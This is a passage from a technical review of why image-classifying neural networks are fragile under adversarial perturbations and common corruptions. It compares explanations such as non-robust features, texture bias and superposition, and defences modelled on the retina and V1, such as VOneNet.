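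Shared features would also explain why attacks transfer between networks, because networks trained on the same kind of data would learn similar brittle patterns. Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on the fixed-rule images. Attacks on the original network more often fooled the designs that learned more from these images.

In a reply titled *Robust Feature Leakage*, Goh (2019) narrowed the claim by arguing that a perturbation might also carry faint traces of robust features, such as a hint of a cat that a person could in principle see. Goh estimated that these traces explain at least 23.5 of the 88 percentage points of accuracy in the random-label experiment. They are less likely to explain the fixed-rule result, because the visible features there are much stronger and point to the wrong answer.

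In *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, Nakkiran (2019) constructed perturbations that carry no useful features. At each step, the attack pushed one CIFAR-10 network towards a wrong category while pushing ten other networks towards the correct one. These perturbations fooled the first network 98.6% of the time, but led a newly trained network to the same wrong answer only 0.8% of the time, compared with 52.1% for ordinary PGD. When Nakkiran repeated the relabelling experiment with them, the new network learned the visible objects under their wrong names, and its accuracy on correctly labelled images was 2.5%, compared with 23.7% for PGD.

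Nakkiran also built a task with no vulnerable features in its data. The images were all black or all white with slight pixel noise, and 10% had the wrong label. A simple classifier can solve the task while withstanding changes of 0.9 per pixel. A ResNet-18 failed under changes of 0.01 when it was trained until it had memorised the wrong labels, but it was robust if training stopped early.

Ilyas and colleagues accepted these results and replied that they had never claimed features explain every adversarial example. They also pointed out that Nakkiran's perturbations did not transfer and that a new network learned nothing from them, as their account predicts, since it links transfer to features. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) keeps the division between features and bugs, and uses the name "adversarial bugs" only for attacks that use blind spots in one particular set of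 weights.

*Defense That Attacks* (2025) reports that attacks computed on adversarially trained networks transfer more than attacks computed on normally trained ones, especially to other adversarially trained networks. This complicates the account of transfer, because adversarial training discourages networks from using brittle features and so might be expected to reduce transfer. The paper attributes the increase to meaningful features that the networks share. Shared features may well cause transfer, but they need not be ones that people can't see.

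### Texture and shape

Some of the patterns that networks rely on are easy to see. Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, made 1,280 pictures that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat with elephant skin. They asked people and networks to classify the pictures, and counted only answers that matched the shape or the texture.

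| Viewer | Chose the shape | Chose the texture |
|---|---|---|
| People | 95.9% | 4.1% |
| AlexNet | 42.9% | 57.1% |
| GoogLeNet | 31.2% | 68.8% |
| ResNet-50 | 22.1% | 77.9% |
| VGG-16 | 17.2% | 82.8% |

The likely reason is that classifying ImageNet images does not require much information about shape. A modified ResNet-50 limited to patches of 9 by 9 pixels, with no information about how the patches fitted together, still ranked the correct category among its top five 70% of the time.

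To remove the shortcut, Geirhos and colleagues repainted every ImageNet picture in the style of a randomly chosen painting, which kept the shapes but made texture useless as a clue. The patch-based network scored only 10% on the new set, Stylized-ImageNet. An ordinary ResNet-50 trained on it classified 81% of the conflict pictures by shape, up from 22%, with no change to its architecture. Training on both the original and the repainted images reduced the mCE from 76.7% to 69.3% and improved accuracy on 13 of the 15 corruptions, none of which had appeared in training.

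Geirhos and colleagues attributed the improvement to the network learning shape, arguing that noise and snow destroy texture sooner than outline. But repainting also makes the training images far more varied, which may help whether or not the network learns shape. Networks trained only on the repainted images were worse at recognizing blurred images, possibly because paintings have many sharp edges.

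Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, dispute the diagnosis. They argue that forcing a network to choose between two conflicting clues distorts the measurement. They instead suppressed shape, texture and colour separately and measured how much accuracy fell each time. In this test, convolutional networks depended mostly on local shape, and newer training methods or designs greatly reduced that dependence. The two studies reach different conclusions about texture, but both suggest that the older networks rely on small regions more than on the whole outline.

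### Coarse and fine detail

Spatial frequency is easier to define exactly than texture. Any image is a sum of wave patterns. Low frequencies are broad waves that carry large areas of light and dark, and high frequencies are narrow waves that carry fine detail. In *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019) removed all but the highest frequencies from ImageNet, leaving images that looked almost blank. Networks trained and tested on these images still reached about 50% accuracy. When the images kept only the lowest frequencies and looked like blobs of colour, accuracy was above 30%. The accuracy on the near-blank images is direct evidence that images contain useful patterns that people barely see.

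Yin and colleagues then added one wave at a time to ordinary images, always at the same strength. A normally trained network made many errors at all but the lowest frequencies. Networks trained with Gaussian noise or adversarial perturbations made far fewer errors at high frequencies but slightly more at the lowest. Li, Ortega Caro and colleagues report that models trained to imitate brain activity similarly rely on low frequencies.

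This helps explain why some remedies improve one corruption and worsen another. Noise contains proportionally more high frequencies than natural images do, while fog and loss of contrast mostly alter low frequencies. The table gives accuracy on corrupted CIFAR-10 images, averaged over five severities. The mCE here uses the ordinarily trained network as its baseline instead of AlexNet.

| Training | All corruptions | Shot noise | Frosted glass | Fog | Contrast | mCE |
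|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 77% | 68% | 57% | 90% | 82% | 100% |
| Gaussian noise | 83% | 92% | 80% | 72% | 57% | 98% |
| Adversarial | 81% | 83% | 80% | 73% | 77% | 108% |
| AutoAugment | 86% | 78% | 76% | 95% | 95% | 64% |

Adversarial training raised average accuracy but worsened the mCE, because the mCE divides a network's errors on each corruption by the baseline's. The ordinary network made few errors in fog, so almost tripling them had a large effect on the mCE. AutoAugment trains on a varied mixture of image transformations, from which Yin and colleagues had removed the brightness and contrast changes. It did best overall, which supports the idea that variety alone can produce much of the gain.

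Frequency does not fully explain the fragility. Yin and colleagues trained a network on random noise with the same mixture of frequencies as fog, and its accuracy in the heaviest fog fell from 74% to 46%. Adversarial perturbations are also not always fine detail. PGD spread its changes across all frequencies when attacking an ordinary network, but changed low frequencies more when attacking an adversarially trained one. Defences that only remove fine detail, such as JPEG compression, therefore leave many perturbations that an attacker can still use.

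In *Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models*, Krishnamachari, Ng and Foo (2023) found that the preferred frequencies depend on the training method and the architecture as well as the data set.

### Interference between stored features

A newer theory concerns how a network stores its learned features. Many researchers think of a feature as a direction in a layer's activity, so that the activity has a large component in the "fur" direction when the image contains fur. A layer with d units can have at most d directions at right angles to one another. If it represents more than d features, some of their directions must overlap, which is called *superposition*. ResNet-18, for example, computes scores for 1,000 ImageNet categories from only 512 numbers.

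Overlap makes the features interfere. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, write the reading of feature j as:

reading of j = activity of j + sum over other features i of (activity of i × overlap between i and j)

In a natural image most features are inactive, so the second term stays small, but an attacker can slightly activate many of them at once. If 50 features each overlap with "cat" by 0.1 and the attacker raises each one by 0.2, the network's reading for "cat" rises by 1, even though the "cat" feature itself has not changed. This is the linear argument applied to features instead of pixels. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) adds that networks can learn thresholds to filter out small false readings, but the thresholds fail when an attacker makes the readings add up.

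Stevinson and colleagues tested the theory on an artificial task in which a small linear network had to pass evidence about several categories through a layer with fewer dimensions than categories. The perturbations found by PGD closely matched those predicted from the overlaps, with a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97, where 1 means the same direction. When the layer had as many dimensions as there were categories, 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial examples.

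The artificial task also suggested why attacks transfer between networks. When the inputs were unrelated, networks trained from different random starts arranged their features differently, and only 5% of attacks transferred. When the inputs were linked in pairs, 33% transferred. Correlations across all the categories made the networks arrange their features almost identically, and 98% of attacks transferred.

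The evidence from photographs is weaker. Stevinson and colleagues added a narrow layer just before the output of vision transformers trained on CIFAR-10. When this layer had two dimensions for the ten categories, the overlaps predicted the attack's side effects on uninvolved categories with a correlation of 0.89, but the correlation was only 0.16 with ten dimensions. The two-dimensional version classified only 58.7% of clean images correctly, so it is a poor stand-in for a working network. Strong weight decay, a common way of keeping weights small during training, produced similar interference without a narrow layer. But CIFAR-10 networks usually have far more dimensions than categories just before the output, so overlap between the categories probably explains little of their fragility, though interference in earlier layers may explain more.

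Stevinson and colleagues claim that superposition is sufficient for vulnerability, but not that it is necessary. The theory also does little to explain why networks are vulnerable to common corruptions, since there is no obvious reason for fog or blur to activate the features in a harmful combination.

### The set of images a network accepts

In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) start from the set of all possible images that a network assigns to a category with a probability above 0.9. If this set extends in almost every direction, any image will be close to some member of it, and a small perturbation will be enough to move the image into the set.

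They sampled the set by starting from images of pure random noise and following the gradient until the network was confident. To count the directions in which the samples varied, they used the participation ratio:

dimension = (λ₁ + λ₂ + … )² ÷ (λ₁² + λ₂² + … )

Each λ is the variance of the samples along one independent direction. If ten variances are equal and the rest are zero, the dimension is 10. For CIFAR-10, which has 3,072 inputs, the set of images an ordinary network accepted had a dimension of about 3,060, while the photographs in a category had a dimension of about 10. For ImageNet, which has 150,528 inputs, the corresponding dimensions were over 130,000 and about 20. CLIP, a model trained to match images with text, accepted a similarly large set, even when the text was gibberish.

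The theory predicts that more robust networks accept smaller sets, and Salvatore and colleagues found this pattern across 18 CIFAR-10 networks. The most robust networks' sets had dimensions of about 250. Samples from the smallest of these sets sometimes looked like a recognisable deer, dog or horse, whereas samples from ordinary networks looked like noise.

These are correlations, and the sampling method may strengthen them. Each sample begins as independent noise, which varies in every direction. If a network becomes confident after a tiny change, the samples are still nearly pure noise, so their dimension must be high. The measured dimension may therefore partly reflect how little the images had to change.

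Kindermans and Staats (2022), in *When adversarial examples are excusable*, offer more direct evidence that adversarial errors occur mostly outside the set of natural images. They used an artificial visual task for which they knew exactly which images could occur. When they restricted the attacks to those images, adversarial errors fell by 90%, and most of the remaining errors were near the true boundary between categories. The same test can't be run on ImageNet because nobody can specify the set of all possible photographs.

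### Why people would differ

If fragility comes from having many inputs and imperfect accuracy, it should affect people too. The linear argument may not apply to people, because it covers only systems that respond almost linearly. Goodfellow and colleagues reported that RBF networks, whose units respond only to inputs near a stored example, resisted perturbations better, though these networks are harder to train. A brain with strongly nonlinear responses might resist perturbations for a similar reason.

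The noise relation is harder to test on people. Laboratory experiments with tens of thousands of trials cannot measure an error rate as low as one in 3.5 million, and a stray click counts as an error. But the isoperimetric theorem implies that if people consistently misclassify some noisy images, other noisy images lie close to the ones they get wrong.

Salvatore and colleagues assume that people accept only a small set of images, but they measured the photographs in the data sets, not people's judgements. People also recognise sketches, silhouettes and grainy pictures, so the set they accept must be larger than a collection of clean photographs.

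Ilyas and colleagues argue that adversarial examples are a human concept, because people decide which changes count as small and nothing in a network's standard training favors the patterns that people can see. This explains why networks use non-robust features, but not why people don't. Human vision also develops by looking at the natural world, which presumably contains many of the same patterns. Something must keep people from depending on them, whether the limits of the eye, the wiring of the cortex or the kind of experience they have. Ilyas and colleagues concluded that robust networks would need human preferences built into their training.

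The texture results raise the same problem. Training on Stylized-ImageNet gave an ordinary ResNet-50 a preference for shape close to a person's, so a feedforward network can learn this preference from data alone. But people develop it without seeing images repainted in random styles.

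## The view that early visual processing is missing

The eye and the early visual cortex discard much of an image before the brain recognises any object in it. The retina compares each point with its surroundings, and the primary visual cortex (V1) then detects edges and stripes of many sizes, using neurons whose responses to the same image vary slightly. An ordinary convolutional network lacks these fixed stages. It learns its first filters from labelled photographs, so it can pick up the non-robust features that Ilyas and colleagues described.

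Some researchers therefore put a fixed model of the retina or V1 at the front of a network and train only the layers behind it. If the fixed stage removes or scrambles the brittle patterns, the later layers cannot learn to depend on them. This would also help explain why people do not depend on them.

### Networks that resemble V1

*Simulating a Primary Visual Cortex at the Front of CNNs Improves Robustness* (Dapello, Marques et al., 2020) compared 30 ImageNet networks with recordings from 102 neurons in macaque V1. The study measured how well each network's units predicted the neurons' responses to 450 images of textures and noise, and how accurate the network remained under very weak PGD attacks. Networks that predicted V1 better were also more robust, with a correlation of 0.85. The correlation was still 0.73 without three adversarially trained networks.

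The correlation does not show which property causes the other. The adversarially trained networks predicted V1 better than any of the other networks, although their training used no brain data, so robustness may make a network resemble V1 rather than the reverse. *Increasing neural network robustness improves match to macaque V1 eigenspectrum* also found that the more V1-like models were more robust, and suggests building V1's properties into networks.

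*Monkey upload* questions whether V1 is a good model to copy. V1 neurons respond to simple edges and bars, so even slight changes to an image can alter their activity. If so, the stability of human vision must come at least partly from later areas.

### How VOneNet works

Dapello and colleagues tested the idea directly with VOneNet, which replaces the first block of an ordinary network with a fixed model of V1 called the VOneBlock. They built versions from AlexNet, ResNet-50 and CORnet-S, which is modelled on the ventral stream.

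The VOneBlock begins with 512 *Gabor filters*. Each one is a small patch of stripes that fades out towards its edges:

G(x, y) = exp(−½(x′²/σₓ² + y′²/σᵧ²)) · cos(2πf·x′ + φ) ÷ (2πσₓσᵧ)

Here x′ and y′ are the pixel coordinates after rotation to the filter's angle, f is the spatial frequency of the stripes, φ is their phase (where the stripes fall within the patch), and σₓ and σᵧ set the size of the patch. The model draws each filter's angle, frequency and size at random from published measurements of V1 neurons, and these values stay fixed during training. It treats an image 224 pixels wide as covering 8 degrees of the visual field, or 28 pixels per degree, so a filter tuned to 2 cycles per degree has stripes that repeat every 14 pixels. The filters measure 25 by 25 pixels, compared with 7 by 7 in the first layer of ResNet-50, so they can fit much broader stripes.

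The next stage imitates the two types of cell that Hubel and Wiesel found. Half of the channels act as simple cells and replace negative responses with zero. The 256 complex-cell channels each combine two filters, a and b, whose stripes are a quarter of a cycle apart:

response = √((a² + b²) ÷ 2)

Suppose a striped pattern lines up with the first filter, so that a = 1 and b = 0. If the pattern moves by an eighth of a cycle, a and b both become 0.71. The complex cell's response is 0.71 in both positions, while the response of a simple cell with the first filter would drop from 1 to 0.71.

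The VOneBlock then adds noise. When a monkey sees the same image repeatedly, the number of spikes from a V1 neuron varies, and the variance is roughly equal to the mean, as in a Poisson distribution. The model first scales its responses to match those of real neurons over 25 milliseconds, which average 0.324 spikes per image. It then replaces each response R with:

noisy response = R + √R × z

where z is a new random number from a standard normal distribution. For a response of 0.324, the noise has a standard deviation of 0.57, so it is larger than the response itself. The noise stays on during both training and testing. Dapello and colleagues used this smooth approximation because true Poisson noise comes in whole numbers, which would cause gradient masking.

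Finally, a small trainable layer compresses the 512 channels to the number that the rest of the ordinary network takes as input. Training uses ImageNet photographs and the usual loss, with no adversarial or corrupted images.

### VOneNet under attacks and corruptions

Dapello and colleagues attacked each network with PGD, using two limits for each of three measures of the size of the image change. The limits were 1/1020 and 1/255 for L∞, 0.15 and 0.6 for L2, and 40 and 160 for L1, the sum of all the absolute changes. These limits are small. The larger L∞ limit is a quarter of RobustBench's limit for ImageNet, and the smaller one is a quarter of one brightness level, too little to change the picture on most screens. Because VOneNet's noise makes each gradient unreliable, the attack averaged ten gradients at every step.

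| Network | Clean images | Average under six attacks | Average on ImageNet-C |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 75.6% | 16.4% | 38.8% |
| ResNet-50 with VOneBlock | 71.7% | 51.1% | 40.0% |
| Adversarially trained ResNet-50 (4/255) | 62.4% | 52.3% | 32.3% |
| ResNet-50 trained on adversarial noise and Stylized ImageNet | 74.1% | 17.3% | 52.6% |

VOneNet improved accuracy under these attacks but lowered accuracy on clean images by 3.9 percentage points. At an L∞ limit of 1/255, ResNet-50 scored 0.8% and the VOneNet version about 30%. Averaging more gradients and tuning the step size lowered the VOneNet figure only to 26%. At 4/255, the limit that RobustBench uses, VOneNet also fell almost to chance. An attack therefore has to be about four times as large to defeat VOneNet as to defeat ResNet-50.

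Dapello and colleagues rank VOneNet above the other defences because its average accuracy over attacks and corruptions is the highest, at 45.6% compared with 42.3% for adversarial training. That ranking depends on using attacks that make only small changes to the image. The adversarially trained network had learned to withstand changes of 4/255, so a test at that limit would favour it. Su and Kempe later retested VOneNet's front end against stronger attacks and replaced it with wavelets.

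The benefit for common corruptions is much smaller, only 1.2 points on average, and it conceals large differences between corruptions:

| Corruption | ResNet-50 | With VOneBlock |
|---|---|---|
| Impulse noise | 24.5% | 31.9% |
| Frosted-glass blur | 26.1% | 35.7% |
| Pixelation | 47.0% | 63.3% |
| Snow | 30.1% | 25.2% |
| Fog | 43.6% | 30.1% |
| Low contrast | 38.8% | 28.5% |

Adversarial training scored only 8.4% on fog and 10.2% on low contrast, which had also been weak points for it on CIFAR-10.

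### Which parts of VOneNet matter

Dapello and colleagues removed or changed one part of the VOneBlock at a time and retrained the network, to find out which parts were responsible. The table shows the difference in accuracy from the full version, in percentage points.

| Change to the VOneBlock | Attacks | Corruptions | Clean images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter properties drawn uniformly | +0.4 | −1.1 | −0.5 |
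| No high-frequency filters | −3.8 | +1.9 | −4.7 |
| No low-frequency filters | −1.6 | −0.7 | +0.1 |
| No complex cells | −4.5 | +0.6 | +0.8 |
| No simple cells | −2.0 | −4.8 | −2.1 |
| No noise | −30.6 | +1.5 | +2.6 |

Noise is by far the most important part of VOneNet's defense against attacks. Without it, the network scored about 20.5% under the six attacks, only 4 points above an ordinary ResNet-50. But when Dapello and colleagues added the same kind of noise after the first block of an ordinary ResNet-50, they got less than half of VOneNet's total improvement on attacks and corruptions. The Gabor filters and the noise help more together than the sum of their separate effects.

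Dapello and colleagues tested whether the noise helps only by confusing the attack. They trained a VOneNet with noise, then switched the noise off during the attack and the test. The network kept more than half of its gain in robustness, so much of the benefit comes from what the later layers learn. These layers never receive exactly the same signal twice during training, so they have to rely on patterns that survive small variations.

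The noise also seems to explain the poor results on fog and low contrast. A response of R has noise of size √R, so its signal-to-noise ratio is also √R, and weaker responses are proportionally noisier. Low contrast weakens the responses and leaves the later layers with less usable signal. When Dapello and colleagues removed the noise, accuracy rose by 12 points on fog and 10 points on low contrast, which brought both scores almost back to ResNet-50's.

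These results weaken the argument from the correlation with V1. The VOneBlock predicted V1 responses about equally well with and without noise, but the two versions differed greatly in robustness. Resembling V1's average responses is therefore not enough to make a network robust, and Dapello and colleagues acknowledge that the relationship remains unexplained. Reviewers for NeurIPS, which published the work, also attributed most of the benefit to the noise and described the improvement on corruptions as marginal. One remained somewhat sceptical after further tests, partly because nobody could explain why the VOneBlock should resist attacks.

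A simpler change, blurring feature maps before shrinking them, can have a similar effect. Many networks skip the blur and keep only some positions in the map, which can turn fine stripes into false coarse ones, an error called aliasing. *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks* compared a VOneNet version of AlexNet with an AlexNet that blurs before shrinking. Both resisted attacks better than the standard AlexNet, and about equally well. The blurring follows from a basic rule of signal processing and requires no measurements from monkeys, so some of the robustness that V1 models provide may not depend on their biological detail.

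### The measured properties of V1

VOneNet's filters have the same mix of angles, sizes and frequencies as neurons in real V1. If copying the brain matters, this mix should work better than an arbitrary one. In VOneNet's own test, drawing these properties from uniform distributions instead lowered accuracy on corruptions by only 1.1 points and did not reduce resistance to attacks.

Barbulescu, Marques and Oliveira (2023) found a larger effect in *Matching the Neuronal Representations of V1 is Necessary to Improve Robustness*. They put VOneBlocks in front of ResNet-18 and trained two versions, with four copies of each, on Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 categories and images of 64 by 64 pixels. One version drew its filter properties from the measured distributions, and the other drew each property independently and uniformly from the same range. They removed the noise from both, so any difference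 had to come from the filters.

| Network | Clean images | Average over 15 corruptions |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 57.7% | 22.1% |
| V1 filters, uniform properties | 55.7% | 21.8% |
| V1 filters, measured properties | 56.6% | 23.9% |

The version with measured properties did better than the uniform version on all 15 corruptions, a relative improvement of nearly 10%. The uniform version did slightly worse than having no V1 model, so in this experiment Gabor filters helped only when their properties matched those of real neurons.

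Barbulescu and colleagues traced the difference to small filters tuned to high frequencies, which are common under uniform sampling but very rare in V1. These filters respond strongly, and in the uniform network they had a large influence on later layers. Both versions had similar numbers of high-frequency filters overall, so the measured version's advantage did not come just from removing fine detail.

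The gain over an ordinary ResNet-18 was still less than 2 points, with a loss of about 1 point on clean images. Barbulescu and colleagues did not test attacks, so their result supports the measured distributions only for corruptions. The result may also depend on the network and the test. *Does training with blurred images bring convolutional neural networks closer to humans* added a VOneBlock to an AlexNet trained on blurred images and found almost no change in how well it recognised filtered images or used global shape.

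*A data-based large-scale model for primary visual cortex* provides some evidence for the biological view. It compared a much more detailed model of V1 with convolutional networks on handwritten digits. Both were trained on clean digits, but the V1 model stayed accurate under much stronger Gaussian noise in the test images. For a fairer comparison, the convolutional networks were also given internal noise during training by randomly setting some activities to zero (*dropout*), but this helped little. However, digits are far easier to classify than photographs, and accuracy under random pixel noise is weak evidence of resistance to attacks.

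### The retina and the thalamus

VOneNet sends pixels straight to V1 and skips the retina and the lateral geniculate nucleus, which is part of the thalamus. Piper, Oliveira and Marques (2024), in *Explicitly Modeling Pre-Cortical Vision with a Neuro-Inspired Front-End Improves CNN Robustness*, built a fixed model of these earlier stages. It adjusts the image for brightness first:

adapted value = (pixel value − local average) ÷ local average

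If a pixel has a value of 0.6 and its surroundings average 0.5, the result is 0.2. Halving the light changes the two numbers to 0.3 and 0.25, but the result is still 0.2, so it does not depend on the overall light level.

The model then applies a filter with an excitatory centre and an inhibitory surround, like the cells that carry signals out of the retina. Three of its four channels compare colours, such as red with green. The fourth imitates parasol cells, which respond to brightness and adjust to contrast, and it has one more step:

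output = response ÷ (0.3 + local contrast)

If the response and the local contrast are both 0.6, the output is 0.67. If fog halves both, the output falls only to 0.5. The network after this stage therefore receives a more stable signal than the raw pixels.

Piper and colleagues trained networks on Tiny ImageNet with the retinal stage, a noise-free VOneBlock, or both in sequence. The corruption figures below are averages over all 15 corruption types.

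| Front end | ResNet-18, clean | ResNet-18, corrupted | VGG-16, clean | VGG-16, corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.0% | 22.0% | 45.1% | 16.8% |
| V1 | 57.4% | 24.3% | 43.1% | 17.3% |
| Retina and thalamus | 57.6% | 24.7% | 43.7% | 19.1% |
| Both | 55.7% | 26.0% | 43.6% | 20.4% |

Together, the two stages raised accuracy on corrupted images by a relative 18% or so for ResNet-18 and 21% for VGG-16, and lowered accuracy on clean images by around 2 points. They seem to provide different benefits, since the combination did better than either alone. But the V1 model alone added little to VGG-16, so its value depends on the network behind it. Even with both stages, ResNet-18 was less than half as accurate on corrupted images as on clean ones. Piper and colleagues did not test adversarial attacks.

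A simpler retinal model shows a similar dependence on the network. Stracke, Nimmermann and colleagues (2025), in *Improved Robustness from Biologically Inspired Sparse Contrast Representations*, replaced the image with a map of local contrast. Their method optionally converts the colours to brightness or to opposing pairs such as red and green. It then blurs the image repeatedly and subtracts the average of the blurred copies from the original:

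contrast = original − average of five increasingly blurred copies

Subtraction reduces an evenly lit wall to zero, whether the wall is bright or dark, but keeps edges. Unlike the division that Piper and colleagues use, it does not fully correct for dim light, because edges still weaken as the light dims. An optional final step sets the weakest values to zero, which makes the map *sparse*.

Stracke and colleagues tested the method on semantic segmentation, in which a network assigns every pixel of an image a label such as road, car or pedestrian. They trained five networks on ordinary street scenes from the Cityscapes data set and tested them on ACDC, which contains scenes with fog, rain, snow and darkness. The scores measure how much the predicted and correct regions overlap, and 100 is perfect. The right-hand column gives the best of three versions of the contrast map.

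| Network | Ordinary images | Best contrast map |
|---|---|---|
| DeepLabV3+ | 23.6 | 34.6 |
| UPerNet | 25.7 | 29.2 |
| SegFormer | 41.1 | 38.9 |
| Mask2Former | 42.1 | 46.8 |
| InternImage | 72.0 | 68.4 |

The contrast map helped three of the networks but harmed the other two, including InternImage, which was by far the most accurate. It did not noticeably reduce performance on the Cityscapes test scenes. Stracke and colleagues could set 60% to 70% of the contrast values to zero with little loss, whereas doing the same to the ordinary colour values steadily lowered accuracy. This could save power and bandwidth in a camera. The evidence on robustness covers light and weather but not attacks. It suggests a strong network may already have learned most of what the contrast map provides.

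### Gap junctions between photoreceptors

Neighbouring light-sensitive cells in the retina share electrical current through direct connections called *gap junctions*. Yue, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Retina gap junctions support the robust perception by warping neural representational geometries*, used these connections as a filter against attacks. Their model has one cell for each pixel, and the voltage V of cell i changes according to:

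C × dV/dt = −g(V − E) + G × sum over neighbours of (neighbour's voltage − V) + current from light

Here C is the cell's capacitance, and the first term on the right returns the voltage to a resting level E at a rate set by g. The middle term makes the voltages of neighbouring cells more alike, with G setting the strength of the connections. This reduces the difference between a pixel that stands out and its neighbours, which smooths away noise. The program simulates 300 milliseconds, keeps each cell's peak voltage, and passes the resulting picture to an ordinary network.

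Yue and colleagues tested the filter on greyscale CIFAR-10 images with FGSM at a budget of 0.015 (about 4/255) and PGD at 0.03 (about 8/255). Under PGD, the filtered versions of ResNet-50, VGG-19 and Inception v3 scored 47.5%, 68.4% and 43.6%. JPEG compression and reducing the number of brightness levels left accuracy at around 10%. Also adding salt-and-pepper noise to the training images raised the PGD scores to 83.1%, 69.1% and 85.0%, compared with a baseline of about 89% for ordinary networks.

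However, these attacks did not account for the filter. Yue and colleagues computed each perturbation from the network alone and then filtered the perturbed image before testing it, so the perturbation was designed for an image that the network never received. They later rewrote the filter as 600 small computing steps, which let the gradient pass back to the original pixels. The filter then gave no protection against FGSM and PGD, which makes its earlier apparent success a clear case of gradient masking.

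Yue and colleagues defend the result by pointing out that the brain has no feedback connections from the cortex to the retina, so the cortex cannot send error signals back through the retinal filter. This may be true of learning in the brain, but it does not protect an artificial network, because an attacker with a copy of the whole system can compute the gradient without any feedback connection inside it. Smoothing may still reduce ordinary noise, which the group studied earlier, but these experiments do not show robustness to attacks that take the filter into account.

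### Sharp vision at the centre

People see fine detail only with the *fovea*, a small pit in the retina that covers about two degrees of the visual field. Vision becomes less detailed outside it, so people move their eyes to see different parts of a scene clearly. An ordinary network samples every part of the image equally, so a faint pattern anywhere can affect its answer.

Copying the eye could help because coarse sampling away from the centre would weaken fine perturbations there, and a change of gaze would shift or rescale a perturbation that an attacker had computed for one view. In 2015, Luo and colleagues proposed a defence based on this idea, which Yue and colleagues describe as removing the background and giving the network only the object. Vuyyuru, Banburski and colleagues reported in 2020 that uneven sampling like the retina's, together with filters of several sizes at each point,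 made networks more resistant to small adversarial perturbations.

This remedy is aimed more at attacks than at corruptions. Fog or blur covers the whole image, so looking at a different place does not remove it. An attacker who knows where the network will look can weaken the defence by concentrating the perturbation there. How much accuracy the network loses on clean images depends on whether the sharp region falls on the object, since a badly placed one discards detail that the network needs.

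### Correlated noise

VOneNet gives each unit independent noise, but variations in the activity of real neurons are often correlated. Preble, Venkatesh and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Variability Enhances Artificial Network Robustness*, tested whether such correlations make noise more useful.

They used a small convolutional network and Fashion-MNIST, a set of greyscale pictures of clothing in ten categories. The procedure had five steps:

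1. Train the network on clean images.
2. Show it clean and altered versions of the same images, and record how the activity of its second layer changes.
3. Calculate the covariance of those changes, meaning how much each unit varies and which units vary together.
4. Add random noise with the same covariance to that layer.
5. Freeze the layers up to that point and retrain the later ones on clean images.

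For example, suppose motion blur always raises or lowers two units together. Correlated noise will also move them together, so the later layers learn to ignore that kind of change. Independent noise would often raise one unit and lower the other, which blur never does, and could hide a difference the network needs to tell a shirt from a coat.

Preble and colleagues compared correlated noise with two simpler kinds, keeping the average variance the same. The attacks in the table had an L∞ budget of 0.16 (about 41/255), which is much larger than the usual limits for colour photographs but common for simple greyscale images. AutoPGD is a version of PGD that adjusts its step size automatically.

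| Change to the image | Correlated noise | Independent, different for each unit | Independent, same for every unit | No noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoPGD attack | 33% | 8% | 4% | 0% |
| Square attack | 75% | 71% | 59% | 6% |
| Motion blur | 64% | 29% | 29% | 30% |
| Snow | 79% | 56% | 49% | 50% |
| Rotation | 63% | 31% | 30% | 28% |
| Elastic distortion | 77% | 79% | 79% | 79% |

Correlated noise helped against both attacks and corruptions, with elastic distortion as the main exception. Its advantage was largest for blur and rotation, where independent noise did almost nothing. Under weaker attacks, the simpler kinds of noise sometimes worked as well or better. A vision transformer tested on CIFAR-10 also resisted PGD attacks better, at budgets of 4/255 and 8/255, when it used correlated noise of a tuned strength.

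The stronger the noise, the lower the accuracy on clean images. Choosing a noise level also requires a compromise, because the strongest noise tested worked best against white-box attacks, while weaker noise worked better against most corruptions.

The results on corruptions are also less general than they appear. The noise for each row of the table was based on the same kind of image change used in the test. The method therefore relied on advance information about the corruption, which ImageNet-C's rules are meant to discourage. Noise based on one white-box attack protected the network about equally well against other white-box attacks, but noise based on motion blur did little against other corruptions.

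Adversarial training did better even against attacks, reaching 74% accuracy under PGD with a budget of 0.1, compared with 57% for correlated noise. Preble and colleagues present their method as a proof of concept and acknowledge that a brain does not receive labelled pairs of clean and altered images to calculate its noise from. They suggest that evolution and local changes in the connections between neurons might produce useful correlations instead, but have not yet shown that this would work.

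## The view that recurrence and feedback are missing

Adding a model of the retina or V1 changes what a network receives, but signals still pass through it only once. In the brain, visual areas also send signals sideways and backwards, so they can keep processing an image after the first signals reach IT. This might let people correct a poor first guess, which a feedforward network cannot do.

### Images that take the brain longer

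Kar et al. (2019) looked for images that take more than a single pass to recognize. They showed 1,320 pictures of ten kinds of object to 88 people, two macaques and AlexNet. Some objects were partly hidden, deformed or set against a cluttered background. Each picture appeared for 100 milliseconds, and the viewer then chose between two objects. The monkeys did far better than AlexNet on 266 of the pictures, called *challenge images*, and about as well as AlexNet on 149 others, called *control images*.

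The researchers also recorded activity at 424 sites in the monkeys' IT cortex. For every 10-millisecond window, they trained a linear classifier to identify the object from this activity, and noted when its accuracy first matched the monkeys'. The median time was 115 milliseconds for control images and 145 for challenge images. A feedforward pass has the same number of steps for every image, so the extra 30 milliseconds suggest extra processing.

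IT neurons' responses to the two groups of images began within about 0.2 milliseconds of each other, so a late start cannot explain the delay. A delay of about 24 milliseconds remained after Kar et al. equalised the images' brightness, contrast and frequency content. It was about as long when the monkeys looked at the images without having to answer, so it does not depend on deliberate effort. AlexNet's activity predicted 44% of the explainable variation in IT responses between 90 and 110 milliseconds, but less than 20% later, when the answers to many challenge images emerged.

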